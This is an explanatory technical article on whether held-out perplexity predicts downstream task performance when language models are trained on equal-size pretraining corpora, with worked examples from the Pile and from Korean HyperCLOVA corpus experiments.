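# Held-out perplexity as a predictor of downstream performance when pretraining corpora of equal size are compared

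## Perplexity, downstream tasks and equal-size comparisons

In pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of text, its pretraining corpus, by predicting each piece of the text from what came before. The choice of corpus shapes what the finished model can do, but training a full-size model on every candidate would cost too much. Researchers therefore often train the same small model on an equal amount of text from each corpus. They can then compare the resulting models by held-out perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text kept out of training, or by downstream tasks, which are benchmarks that count correct answers or grade the quality of output. The corpus that gives the best perplexity does not always give the best downstream results.

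### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, in units called nats. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss. To evaluate the model, researchers run it over held-out text with the weights frozen and add up the losses. For a text of *T* tokens, the total loss *L* and the perplexity are

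$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}.$$

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for Paloma, a collection of test texts from 546 domains. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains perplexity intuitively as roughly the number of random draws from the model's predictions it takes to get the right word. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000.

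Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because the formula divides the total loss by the number of tokens. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte text is 600 nats and its tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, the average loss is 2.4 nats per token and the perplexity is 11.0. A second model with the same total loss, but a tokenizer that cuts the text into 200 tokens, has an average loss of 3.0 nats and a perplexity of 20.1, even though both models gave the text the same probability. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizers, describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

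Bits per byte removes the token count. It converts the total loss to bits and divides by the length of the text in bytes, *B*:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2} = \frac{T}{B}\,\log_2(\text{perplexity}).$$

In the example, 600 / (1,000 × 0.693) gives 0.866 bits per byte for either tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the same conversion to 18,523 held-out documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles.

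Bits per byte still favours some tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, the best value came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A comparison of corpora can avoid this problem by using one tokenizer throughout, which is also the preferred option in the Paloma guidelines. *T*/*B* is then fixed for any test text, so perplexity and bits per byte rank the models in the same order.

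### How a benchmark turns likelihoods into a score

Many downstream tasks for pretrained models are multiple-choice questions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that software cannot reliably tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and a fixed list of options avoids the need to. The software appends each option to the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

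Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate the procedure with a question from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions: which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system? The log-likelihoods below are invented, and the byte counts include the space before each answer.

| Option | Bytes | Log-likelihood (nats) | Log-likelihood per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| breathing mask (correct) | 15 | −9.6 | −0.64 |
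| safety goggles | 15 | −10.8 | −0.72 |
| rubber gloves | 14 | −11.9 | −0.85 |
| lead apron | 11 | −8.8 | −0.80 |

On raw totals the model wrongly picks "lead apron", partly because every extra token lowers an option's total. If each total is divided by the option's length, the model picks "breathing mask". Benchmark designers also choose what the prompt contains. In the cloze format it contains only the question, and the software scores the full text of each answer. In the letter format it also lists the labelled options, and the software scores the labels A to D. The choice of format can change scores substantially. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion set, Biderman and colleagues measured 40.2% for Falcon-7B in the cloze format and 25.9% in the letter format, which is about what random guessing among four options would score. Mistral-7B did better in the letter format, scoring 72.4%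 compared with 50.1% in the cloze format.

Accuracy keeps only the identity of the winning option. Answer likelihood keeps the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, average it over the *N* questions of a benchmark:

$$\text{answer likelihood} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{correct answer}_i \mid \text{question}_i).$$

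They usually adjust each likelihood for the answer's length. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) instead report bits per byte of the correct answer, which for "breathing mask" would be 9.6 / (15 × 0.693), or 0.92.

Answer likelihood is calculated in the same way as perplexity on general text, but on different text. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for an evaluation library, describes a setting for each. One scores every byte of a document, while the other scores only the answer and uses the question as context. Answer likelihood is much closer to what the benchmark measures than perplexity on news articles is, because it shows how much probability a model gives to the correct answers to a particular set of questions.

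Even so, answer likelihood and accuracy can diverge. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into one term for producing any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one among them. (A third term, for the exact wording, is zero when each option has only one wording.) In the invented example, the four options have a combined probability of about 0.00025, which makes the first term 8.3 nats. The correct option holds 28% of that probability, which makes the second term 1.3 nats. Accuracy on the raw totals depends only on how the options share their probability, so a model could lower the first term by several nats without answering any more questions correctly.

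Schaeffer and Koyejo found that most of the difference between models with different tokenizers was in the part that does not affect accuracy. They did not test models trained on different corpora, but something similar could happen with them. *DataDecide* suggests that a high total probability on all the options, including the wrong ones, may be a sign that the training data covered the subject.

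### What "equal size" can mean

In a size-matched comparison, researchers train the same model separately on equal amounts of each corpus. They may measure the amount in bytes, training tokens or unique tokens, and amounts that are equal by one measure may differ by another.

A tokenizer may split one corpus into more tokens than another of the same size in bytes. A 40 GB corpus holds 10 billion tokens at 4 bytes per token and 12.5 billion at 3.2, so one pass through the second gives the model a quarter more predictions to learn from. Changing the tokenizer also changes the token count. In one set of models that Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed, every model was trained on the same documents in the same order, but the token counts ranged from 9.0 to 10.5 billion.

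The number of training tokens includes every token the model processes, counting repeats. For a fixed model, training on equal numbers of tokens takes roughly equal computation. *Paloma* trains six models of one billion parameters (adjustable weights) on about 150 billion tokens each, and *DataDecide* extends the design to 25 corpora with up to 100 billion tokens each.

The unique token count of a corpus excludes repeated text. With a budget of 100 billion training tokens, a model makes four passes over a corpus of 25 billion unique tokens but only one over a corpus of 100 billion. Both runs use the same compute, but the second trains on four times as much distinct text. This matters most for heavily filtered corpora, because filtering leaves fewer unique tokens.

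The model's starting point also affects what the comparison measures. Pretraining from scratch begins with random weights, so the model learns nearly everything from the corpus under test. Continued pretraining takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further, usually on a specialised domain such as law or medicine. The comparison then measures what each corpus adds to, or damages in, the model's existing knowledge.

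Results may not carry over between continued pretraining and training from scratch. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian search company Yandex, describes data methods that had helped in continued pretraining but did not always help when training from scratch. The from-scratch runs were also much longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

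### Measuring agreement between rankings

To say how well perplexity predicts task scores across several corpora, researchers compare two rankings. Spearman correlation works on the difference *d* between each corpus's positions in the two rankings. For *n* corpora without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because lower perplexity is better but higher accuracy is better, the sign flips when the correlation is computed from the raw values, and −1 means that both measures rank the corpora in the same order from best to worst.

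Decision accuracy asks a more practical question. For every pair of corpora, does the predictor pick the one that truly does better on the target? *DataDecide* defines it as

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the predictor picks the true winner}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose corpora A, B and C lead to task scores of 52%, 50% and 47%, and to perplexities of 14, 17 and 16. Ranking them by perplexity gives the order A, C, B. Only the pair B and C is in the wrong order, so decision accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. Picking one of the six possible orders at random would get 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 or 0 pairs right, an average of 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, and would produce the perfect order one time in six. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and guessing would almost never produce the perfect order.

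The "true" ranking is itself uncertain. When Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues repeated their billion-parameter runs with new random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy reached 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tasks. The scoring method can matter even more. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used two setups to score six Norwegian models that differed only in their pretraining data, each after 100 billion training tokens. One setup used the cloze format and accuracy, while the other used the letter format and answer likelihood and combined the tasks differently. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, of −0.6, meaning that only 3 of the 15 pairs of models were in the same order in both. MADLAD-400 ranked first in one and last in the other, so no perplexity measurement could have predicted both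 rankings well.

### Why researchers use perplexity, and what they ask of it

Perplexity is easy to measure because it needs only one pass over ordinary documents, with no questions to write or answers to check. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues point out that specialists in any field could contribute a test by collecting texts, and could renew it later by collecting more.

Held-out perplexity is also smooth, because every token adds a graded amount to the loss. Accuracy scores each question as 0 or 1, so a model's probability for the right answer can rise steadily without improving its score until that answer overtakes the others. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found much more variance in task results than in validation loss, the average loss on held-out text. Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on ARC-Challenge vary over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints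 (saved copies) of billion-parameter training runs.

Accuracy may be almost uninformative for small models. Mathematics and programming benchmarks are often so hard for them that accuracy is near zero whichever corpus they were trained on, while their losses still differ. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Heineman and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of scores between models to the fluctuation between checkpoints. It was 2.0 for the usual pass rate and 41.8 for bits per byte of the correct solutions. The higher ratio applies to likelihood on the benchmark's own answers, not to perplexity on general text, which is also smooth but can still rank corpora wrongly.

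Perplexity can predict task scores within one corpus without predicting which of two corpora gives higher scores. Within a corpus, it is predictive if scores rise as perplexity falls, for instance because the model is larger or trains for longer. Between corpora, it is predictive if the corpus with the lower perplexity also gives the higher scores when model and training budget are the same. Suppose that training on corpus A takes a model from a perplexity of 20 and a score of 40% to 15 and 50%, and training on corpus B takes it from 18 and 35% to 13 and 45%. Scores rise as perplexity falls on both corpora, but the model trained on B ends with the lower perplexity and the lower score.

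Pooling models of different sizes can hide how weakly two measures are related among models of the same size. Schaeffer and Koyejo re-examined a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, in which two loss measures had a correlation of 0.989 across models of many sizes. Larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the average for each model size. The same can happen with perplexity and task scores, so a near-perfect correlation across model sizes is weak evidence about how two corpora compare at one size.

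Within a single training setup, most evidence suggests that held-out perplexity predicts downstream performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tried several ways of stretching limited data at several model sizes, and all its runs fell on one curve relating validation bits per byte to task results. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested seven ways of altering the training text on the fly. All seven beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0%, though the ranking by loss did not quite match the ranking by accuracy. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied a setting that keeps a model's weights small and found that some models with lower validation loss did worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

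The choice of held-out text can matter even in experiments that don't compare corpora. While tuning learning rate and batch size, the Yandex team ranked its models by loss and by mean benchmark score. The two rankings agreed only 42% when loss was measured on documents held out from the training data, compared with 87% to 94% on other validation sets. The team had chosen some of those sets because loss on them agreed with benchmark scores, which partly explains the higher figures.

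The choice is even harder when comparing corpora, because a test text may resemble one corpus more than another. In the Paloma experiments, Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking the six corpora by perplexity on a given source could produce the same order as some tasks but a different order from others.

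## The Pile against two Common Crawl corpora at 40 GB each

In 2020, the research group EleutherAI ran an early size-matched comparison of open corpora to test the Pile, its 825 GiB collection of mostly English text from 22 sources, against ordinary web pages. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, trained the same model on the Pile and on two corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Training on the Pile gave by far the best perplexity on the Pile's own held-out text, but only a very small lead on the one task that the team scored by accuracy. The ranking of the two web corpora depended on the test.

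### The experiment

Web pages make up 18% of the Pile, biomedical articles from PubMed Central 14% and a collection of books called Books3 12%. The rest includes code, arXiv papers, court opinions, patents, subtitles and emails. The first comparison corpus was the English part of CC-100, about 300 GiB of web text filtered using a language model trained on Wikipedia. The second was a sample of raw Common Crawl text, filtered only to keep English pages.

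Gao and colleagues cut each corpus to about 40 GB and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each from scratch, using the GPT-3 architecture. They also removed training text that shared 13 consecutive words with the evaluation sets. They said that using equal sizes favored CC-100, which in full was only about a third as large as the Pile.

The three samples were equal in bytes, but the two Common Crawl samples probably held fewer tokens than the Pile sample. The Pile averages 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte, so 40 GB of it contains about 11.7 billion tokens. Its code and LaTeX (the markup language of many scientific papers) break into more tokens per byte than ordinary prose does.

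The team evaluated each model on the Pile's test set (a random 0.1% of the collection), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and LAMBADA (passages from novels). In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of each passage, and the team reported both perplexity on the final token and accuracy, the share of passages completed correctly.

| Training corpus | Pile test text (BPB) | WikiText (perplexity) | LAMBADA (perplexity) | LAMBADA (accuracy) |
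|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.9433 | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 1.3293 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.1275 | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8% |

At the Pile's average number of tokens per byte, the first column corresponds to perplexities of about 9.3, 23.1 and 14.4.

WikiText perplexity correctly predicts which corpus gives higher LAMBADA accuracy in all three pairs. Bits per byte on the Pile and perplexity on LAMBADA are each right for two pairs, but LAMBADA perplexity's mistake is less important. It ranks CC-100 above the Pile, although the Pile model was 0.4 percentage points more accurate. LAMBADA has about 5,000 test passages, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points and the two corpora are effectively tied. Small disagreements like this can easily arise because loss can change without affecting which passages the model gets right.

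The ranking on the Pile's text is more seriously wrong. It puts raw Common Crawl well ahead of CC-100, but the model trained on CC-100 was 5.9 points more accurate.

### The advantage of same-source test text

The Pile's large lead in the first column comes partly from the test set, which is a random sample of the Pile and so contains the same 22 sources in the same formats as the training text. The web corpora contain some of those sources only in small amounts. To show how much this matters, the table gives results for ten of the 22 sources, in bits per byte, ordered by the gap between CC-100 and the Pile.

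| Test text | The Pile | CC-100 | Raw Common Crawl | CC-100 minus the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics (school-style problems) | 1.52 | 3.18 | 2.62 | 1.66 |
| EuroParl (European Parliament proceedings) | 1.12 | 2.71 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| ArXiv | 0.79 | 1.82 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| PubMed Central | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
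| Books3 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| OpenSubtitles (film and TV) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| BookCorpus2 (novels) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

The largest gaps are on mathematics problems, parliamentary proceedings in 21 languages, code and LaTeX, all of which are scarce in English web text. In a rough calculation that weights each source by its share of the corpus, PubMed Central, ArXiv and GitHub account for more than half of the Pile's overall lead over CC-100, although they make up only 31% of its text. Web pages, where the gap is small, make up 18% of the text and account for about 4% of the lead.

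ArXiv papers are 9% of the Pile, which would be about 3.6 GB of a 40 GB sample with the same proportions. A model can learn from that much text how papers are organised, which technical words tend to occur together and how LaTeX commands open and close, all of which make the next token in a held-out paper easier to predict. Removing 13-word runs that also appear in the test documents deletes copies of those documents but leaves thousands of similar papers in the training set, so the model keeps this advantage.

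A low loss on held-out arXiv papers is useful evidence that a model can handle arXiv papers. It is much weaker evidence that the training corpus is better in general, because a model usually does well on text from the sources it was trained on. WikiText and LAMBADA are not fully neutral tests either. The Pile includes Wikipedia, with each article repeated up to three times, and BookCorpus2, an expanded version of the collection from which LAMBADA's passages come.

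A similar pattern appears in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), which describes a contest to design better evaluations for early training. The organisers compared a model trained only on web text with one trained on a mixture that included scientific text. The two models had similar losses on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus in the first model's training data. The gap was larger on every other validation set, and often exceeded the entire fall in loss during training.

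Loss on text from a training source can also improve while task scores do not. Marin, an open project that trained an 8-billion-parameter model, tested candidate sources by briefly training a mostly trained model further on about 70% of its usual data and 30% of the new source. Sources with a reputation for quality, such as arXiv and Wikipedia, consistently lowered loss on validation sets from the same or similar sources. But none of these runs beat the usual mixture on downstream tasks until the team added FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions and answers. The best results came from 70% usual data, 15% FLAN and 15% of the high-quality source.

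The Marin team thinks that ordinary web text contains more multiple-choice questions and similar material than papers and encyclopedia articles do. If so, replacing much of the web text would remove examples of the format that benchmarks use. This would explain why adding FLAN helped, although a run with 30% FLAN and no high-quality source did worse than the usual mixture.

### Why raw Common Crawl and CC-100 changed places

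The comparison between the two web corpora is more informative, because neither was the source of the Pile's test set. The model trained on raw Common Crawl had the lower loss on 21 of the 22 sources, all except film and television subtitles, but it did worse on WikiText and LAMBADA.

Gao and colleagues suggest that CC-100 fell behind raw Common Crawl because of how it was filtered. They say the filter measured each web page's perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia and discarded pages whose perplexity was too high or too low. This would have removed text very unlike Wikipedia and text very close to it, leaving a less varied corpus. The sizes of the gaps fit this explanation, since CC-100 fell furthest behind on EuroParl, YouTube subtitles and GitHub, where much of the text looks nothing like an English encyclopedia article.

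A loss of variety does not fully explain the results, because even on the parts of the Pile closest in subject to WikiText and LAMBADA, the corpora ranked in the opposite order. CC-100 did worse on the Pile's Wikipedia text, at 1.18 bits per byte compared with 1.03, but much better on WikiText, which also comes from Wikipedia. It also had the higher loss on the novels in BookCorpus2 but the better results on LAMBADA, which also comes from novels.

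Selecting training text that resembles Wikipedia does not necessarily help a model predict Wikipedia. *DataMan* (2025) compares ways of choosing training text from RedPajama, a mixed corpus that includes Wikipedia. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text was 10.29 with uniform sampling and 23.91 with DSIR, a method that picks documents whose short word sequences resemble those of a target, in this case Wikipedia. Overall perplexity was also higher with DSIR, at 13.37 compared with 10.75. Filtering CC-100 by closeness to Wikipedia could therefore have made the model trained on it worse at predicting the Pile's version of Wikipedia, but that would not explain the model's good result on WikiText.

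Formatting may be part of the explanation, since two collections of the same articles can differ in spacing, headings and markup. Even small differences can visibly affect loss. When the Marin team lengthened the periods in which it lowered the learning rate, loss fell on web text and Wikipedia but jumped on Reddit and Twitter text. The jump occurred because some of the test texts ended in a space, unlike the training documents. As the model fit its training format more closely, it gave that final space a lower probability. Gao and colleagues did not test whether formatting had a similar effect with their web corpora, so both this explanation and their own remain hypotheses.

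### What later comparisons add

The 2020 experiment provides limited evidence about downstream performance. Gao and colleagues compare only three corpora and report no repeats under different random seeds. Their only accuracy score comes from LAMBADA, which is a word-prediction test. That test contains no science questions, arithmetic or programming, so it could not show whether the Pile's low loss on papers and code made the model more useful for such work.

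The particular 40 GB sample probably mattered less. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web corpora and trained a 400-million-parameter model on each sample. Accuracy differed little between samples of the same corpus, so chance in sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 5.9 points between CC-100 and raw Common Crawl.

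The Pile does less well on a wider set of tasks. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora and averaged their scores on 11 tasks. The Pile came seventh with 0.54. Nemotron-CC-HQ, a heavily filtered web corpus, came first with 0.64, followed by two other filtered web corpora, DCLM with 0.59 and FineWeb-Edu with 0.57. The Pile stayed sixth or seventh whichever single task the team left out of the average.

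Most of the corpora ranked above the Pile are newer than CC-100, so this ranking does not directly overturn the 2020 result. C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl from 2019, is closer in age to the Pile. A model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from C4 averaged 0.548, about the same as the Pile model. The team had tuned the training settings on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which may have favoured those corpora slightly, and did not measure variation between seeds. Even so, if the Pile had a clear advantage over web text from its own period, it should have appeared in the average.

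Nezhurina and colleagues do not report held-out perplexity for each corpus. Their results show that the Pile's lead on its own test text predicted performance on these tasks poorly, but perplexity on some other text might have predicted the ranking well.

Task scores also depend on what a corpus contains. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora, including the Pile and the web corpora OSCAR and FineWeb. FineWeb gave the best result on most benchmarks. The team's own corpus, openly licensed and rich in scholarly text, came first on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam and science questions. It was well behind the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday knowledge. The team points to earlier work linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials,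 hobbies and sports, which its corpus covers poorly.

Kim and colleagues measured this kind of match directly. For a benchmark with word frequencies *Q* and a corpus with word frequencies *P*, they calculated

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log P(w),$$

the unigram cross-entropy, which is low when the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. It needs only word counts, so it is not the perplexity of a trained model. The team trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and compared them on eight benchmarks. On all eight, the corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. FineWeb-Edu came first on four benchmarks of science and factual knowledge, DCLM on two of everyday reasoning, and the older C4 on HellaSwag and PIQA.

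These corpora differ in much more than their word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied how closely the training data matched the benchmarks within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM's documents by how much each lowered the cross-entropy on seven target benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of them, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on the seven targets rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy. On four other benchmarks, accuracy varied with no clear trend.

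## Five Korean corpora of 27 billion tokens each

In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared five Korean corpora of equal size on several tasks. On the three main tasks, the corpus with the lower perplexity gave the better score only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

### The experiment

The text came from the training corpus of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3 from the web company NAVER. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the full corpus of about 560 billion tokens. Shin and colleagues separated it by source and compared five sources at equal size: blogs (Blog), online communities (Cafe), a question-and-answer site (KiN), comment threads (Comments) and news articles (News). KiN has only 27 billion tokens, and the team cut the other four to that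 size.

They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on each corpus. Every model used the same vocabulary and trained for 72,000 steps, or about 150 billion tokens, so it went through its 27 billion unique tokens more than five times. To measure perplexity, they pooled 70,000 held-out texts, 10,000 from each of seven sources. The sources were the five above plus Ency, a set of encyclopedias, and Modu, a collection of public datasets that is mostly news and other written Korean.

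The team tested the models by few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. NSMC and YNAT prompts each contain 70 examples. In NSMC, the model labels a film review as positive or negative, and in YNAT it sorts a news headline into one of seven topics. In KorQuAD, the model is given a passage from Korean Wikipedia with four questions and answers, and then answers a fifth question. KorQuAD's F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, while YNAT's F1 combines precision and recall.

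| Training corpus (27B unique tokens) | Perplexity | NSMC (accuracy) | KorQuAD (F1) | YNAT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog | 165.6 | 80.3% | 23.4 | 48.2 |
| Cafe | 169.8 | 49.9% | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| KiN | 187.8 | 54.7% | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| Comments | 229.7 | 80.5% | 31.5 | 25.8 |
| News | 239.8 | 50.6% | 8.0 | 27.2 |
| *Always giving the commonest label* | – | 50.4% | 0 | 8.3 |

### Counting the pairs

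Shin and colleagues did not calculate decision accuracy, but it can be calculated from their scores. In the count below, "right" means that the corpus with the lower perplexity also had the higher task score.

| Pair (lower perplexity first) | NSMC | KorQuAD | YNAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, Cafe | right | right | right |
| Blog, KiN | right | right | right |
| Blog, Comments | wrong | wrong | right |
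| Blog, News | right | right | right |
| Cafe, KiN | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Cafe, Comments | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Cafe, News | wrong | right | wrong |
| KiN, Comments | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| KiN, News | right | right | wrong |
| Comments, News | right | right | wrong |
| **Decision accuracy** | **5 of 10** | **6 of 10** | **4 of 10** |

The corpus with lower held-out perplexity also gave better downstream performance in 15 of 30 pairwise comparisons. The Spearman correlation between the perplexity and performance rankings, where 1 means full agreement, was 0 on NSMC, 0.3 on KorQuAD and 0 on YNAT. For translation, lower perplexity matched better performance in 7 of 10 pairs from Korean into English and 6 of 10 from English into Korean.

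Blog had low perplexity and performed well downstream. The corpus with lower perplexity did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons that involve Blog, but in only 5 of the other 18. Many of the wrong predictions involve Cafe. Its perplexity was almost as low as Blog's, but on both classification tasks it did about as well as always giving the most common label. Comments did better than Cafe on all three tasks, although its perplexity was 60 points higher.

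Perplexity misranked some pairs whose scores were far apart, so the near-ties do not explain the result. On NSMC, Blog and Comments scored about 80% and the other three corpora scored 50% to 55%. The corpus with lower perplexity scored higher in four of the six pairs that match one of the top two with one of the other three. On YNAT, the corpora fell into three groups, with Blog well ahead of Comments and News, which were well ahead of Cafe and KiN. The corpus with lower perplexity scored higher in four of the eight pairs drawn from different groups.

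### Same perplexity, different abilities

Perplexity predicted downstream performance much better within a single training run. Shin and colleagues followed a model trained on the full HyperCLOVA corpus and found that its few-shot scores rose as its perplexity fell. They show this for only one run, but it is consistent with other experiments that vary a single training setup.

Combining two corpora could produce abilities that neither gave alone. On KorQuAD, the KiN model scored 19.0 and the Ency model 11.9, but a model trained on both corpora scored 61.0. The mixture has 28.7 billion unique tokens, close to the Blog corpus's 27 billion, and the models trained on the mixture and on Blog had almost the same perplexity (164.7 and 165.6). But the mixture model was 38 points ahead on KorQuAD, and the Blog model was 21 points ahead on NSMC. Shin and colleagues suggest that the mixture model learned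 to handle encyclopedia passages from Ency and questions and answers from KiN, and that KorQuAD needs both skills.

Mixing corpora did not always help. A model trained on Cafe and News had a lower perplexity, 154.2, but scored only 22.7 on KorQuAD and 8.2 on YNAT. Comparing the perplexities of mixtures with those of single corpora also requires care, because a mixture covers more of the sources in the validation set.

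### Prompts, model size and the validation mix

Few-shot scores partly measure whether a model can use a long prompt. The team also tested models trained on the full-size corpora (27 to 150 billion tokens) without any examples in the prompt. The News model scored 48.0 on YNAT with no examples and 14.4 with 70. Adding examples also lowered the scores of Cafe and KiN by about 27 points each. These models had evidently learned something about news topics, but the long prompt interfered with their answers.

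Perplexity predicted scores somewhat better when the models saw no examples. It correctly ordered all ten pairs of the five full-size models on NSMC and seven on YNAT, compared with eight and six when the same models saw examples. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on each task, narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five models much further, from 33 points to 1.4 on NSMC and from 51 to 2.5 on YNAT.

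The models were also small, which may have exaggerated the differences. In the original HyperCLOVA experiments by Kim and colleagues, KorQuAD F1 rose from 23.9 at 137 million parameters to 73.0 at 1.3 billion and 84.9 at 82 billion. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 27 billion tokens of Blog therefore did no better than a model a tenth of its size trained on the full mix. Larger models might learn to use the prompt from corpora that were not enough for the small ones.

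The validation set is a less likely cause of the poor predictions. It favours KiN, whose model had a perplexity of 50 on held-out KiN text, compared with 139 for the next best model. Without that text, KiN's overall perplexity would rise from 188 to about 234, close to those of Comments and News. A fairer test compares two corpora at a time and leaves out the held-out text from both. For the full-size models, this keeps the order of nine of the ten pairs and makes Comments and News practically equal. Testing models on text from their own source therefore does not explain why Cafe ranked so far above Comments on perplexity.

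### Five passes over the same text

Each of the five models was trained for about 5.6 passes over its corpus. For Blog, the team had enough text to vary the amount of repetition while keeping the number of training tokens at 150 billion.

| Unique tokens of Blog | Passes | Perplexity | NSMC (accuracy) | KorQuAD (F1) | YNAT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150B | 1 | 152.4 | 83.5% | 69.3 | 60.7 |
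| 54B | 2.8 | 155.7 | 83.1% | 68.1 | 58.0 |
| 27B | 5.6 | 165.6 | 80.3% | 23.4 | 48.2 |

Cutting the Blog corpus from 150 billion tokens to 54 billion made little difference. At 27 billion, perplexity was 9% higher than at 150 billion, but the KorQuAD score was 46 points lower. Repetition alone probably did not cause such a large drop. The model trained on a mixture of KiN and Ency had about as few unique tokens and scored 61.0, and the Modu model, trained on 5.9 billion tokens repeated about 25 times, scored 49.3. Each model also had only one KorQuAD trial, because each passage has only five questions and the prompt uses all of them. The 27-billion-token Blog model may therefore have scored low by chance.

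Later research suggests that five passes over a whole corpus should raise held-out loss only slightly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its validation loss was 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

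$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is about 15. For 27 billion unique tokens and 150 billion training tokens, *R* is 4.6 and *D′* is about 133 billion. By this estimate, repetition cost the Korean models about as much as losing a ninth of their training tokens.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tolerance for repetition grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. They estimate that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after

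$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{\text{training tokens}}{\text{parameters}}\right)^{0.24}$$

passes. At the Korean models' 115 tokens per parameter, this gives about eight passes, although the models behind the formula had at most 361 million parameters. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that, at a fixed model size, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes.

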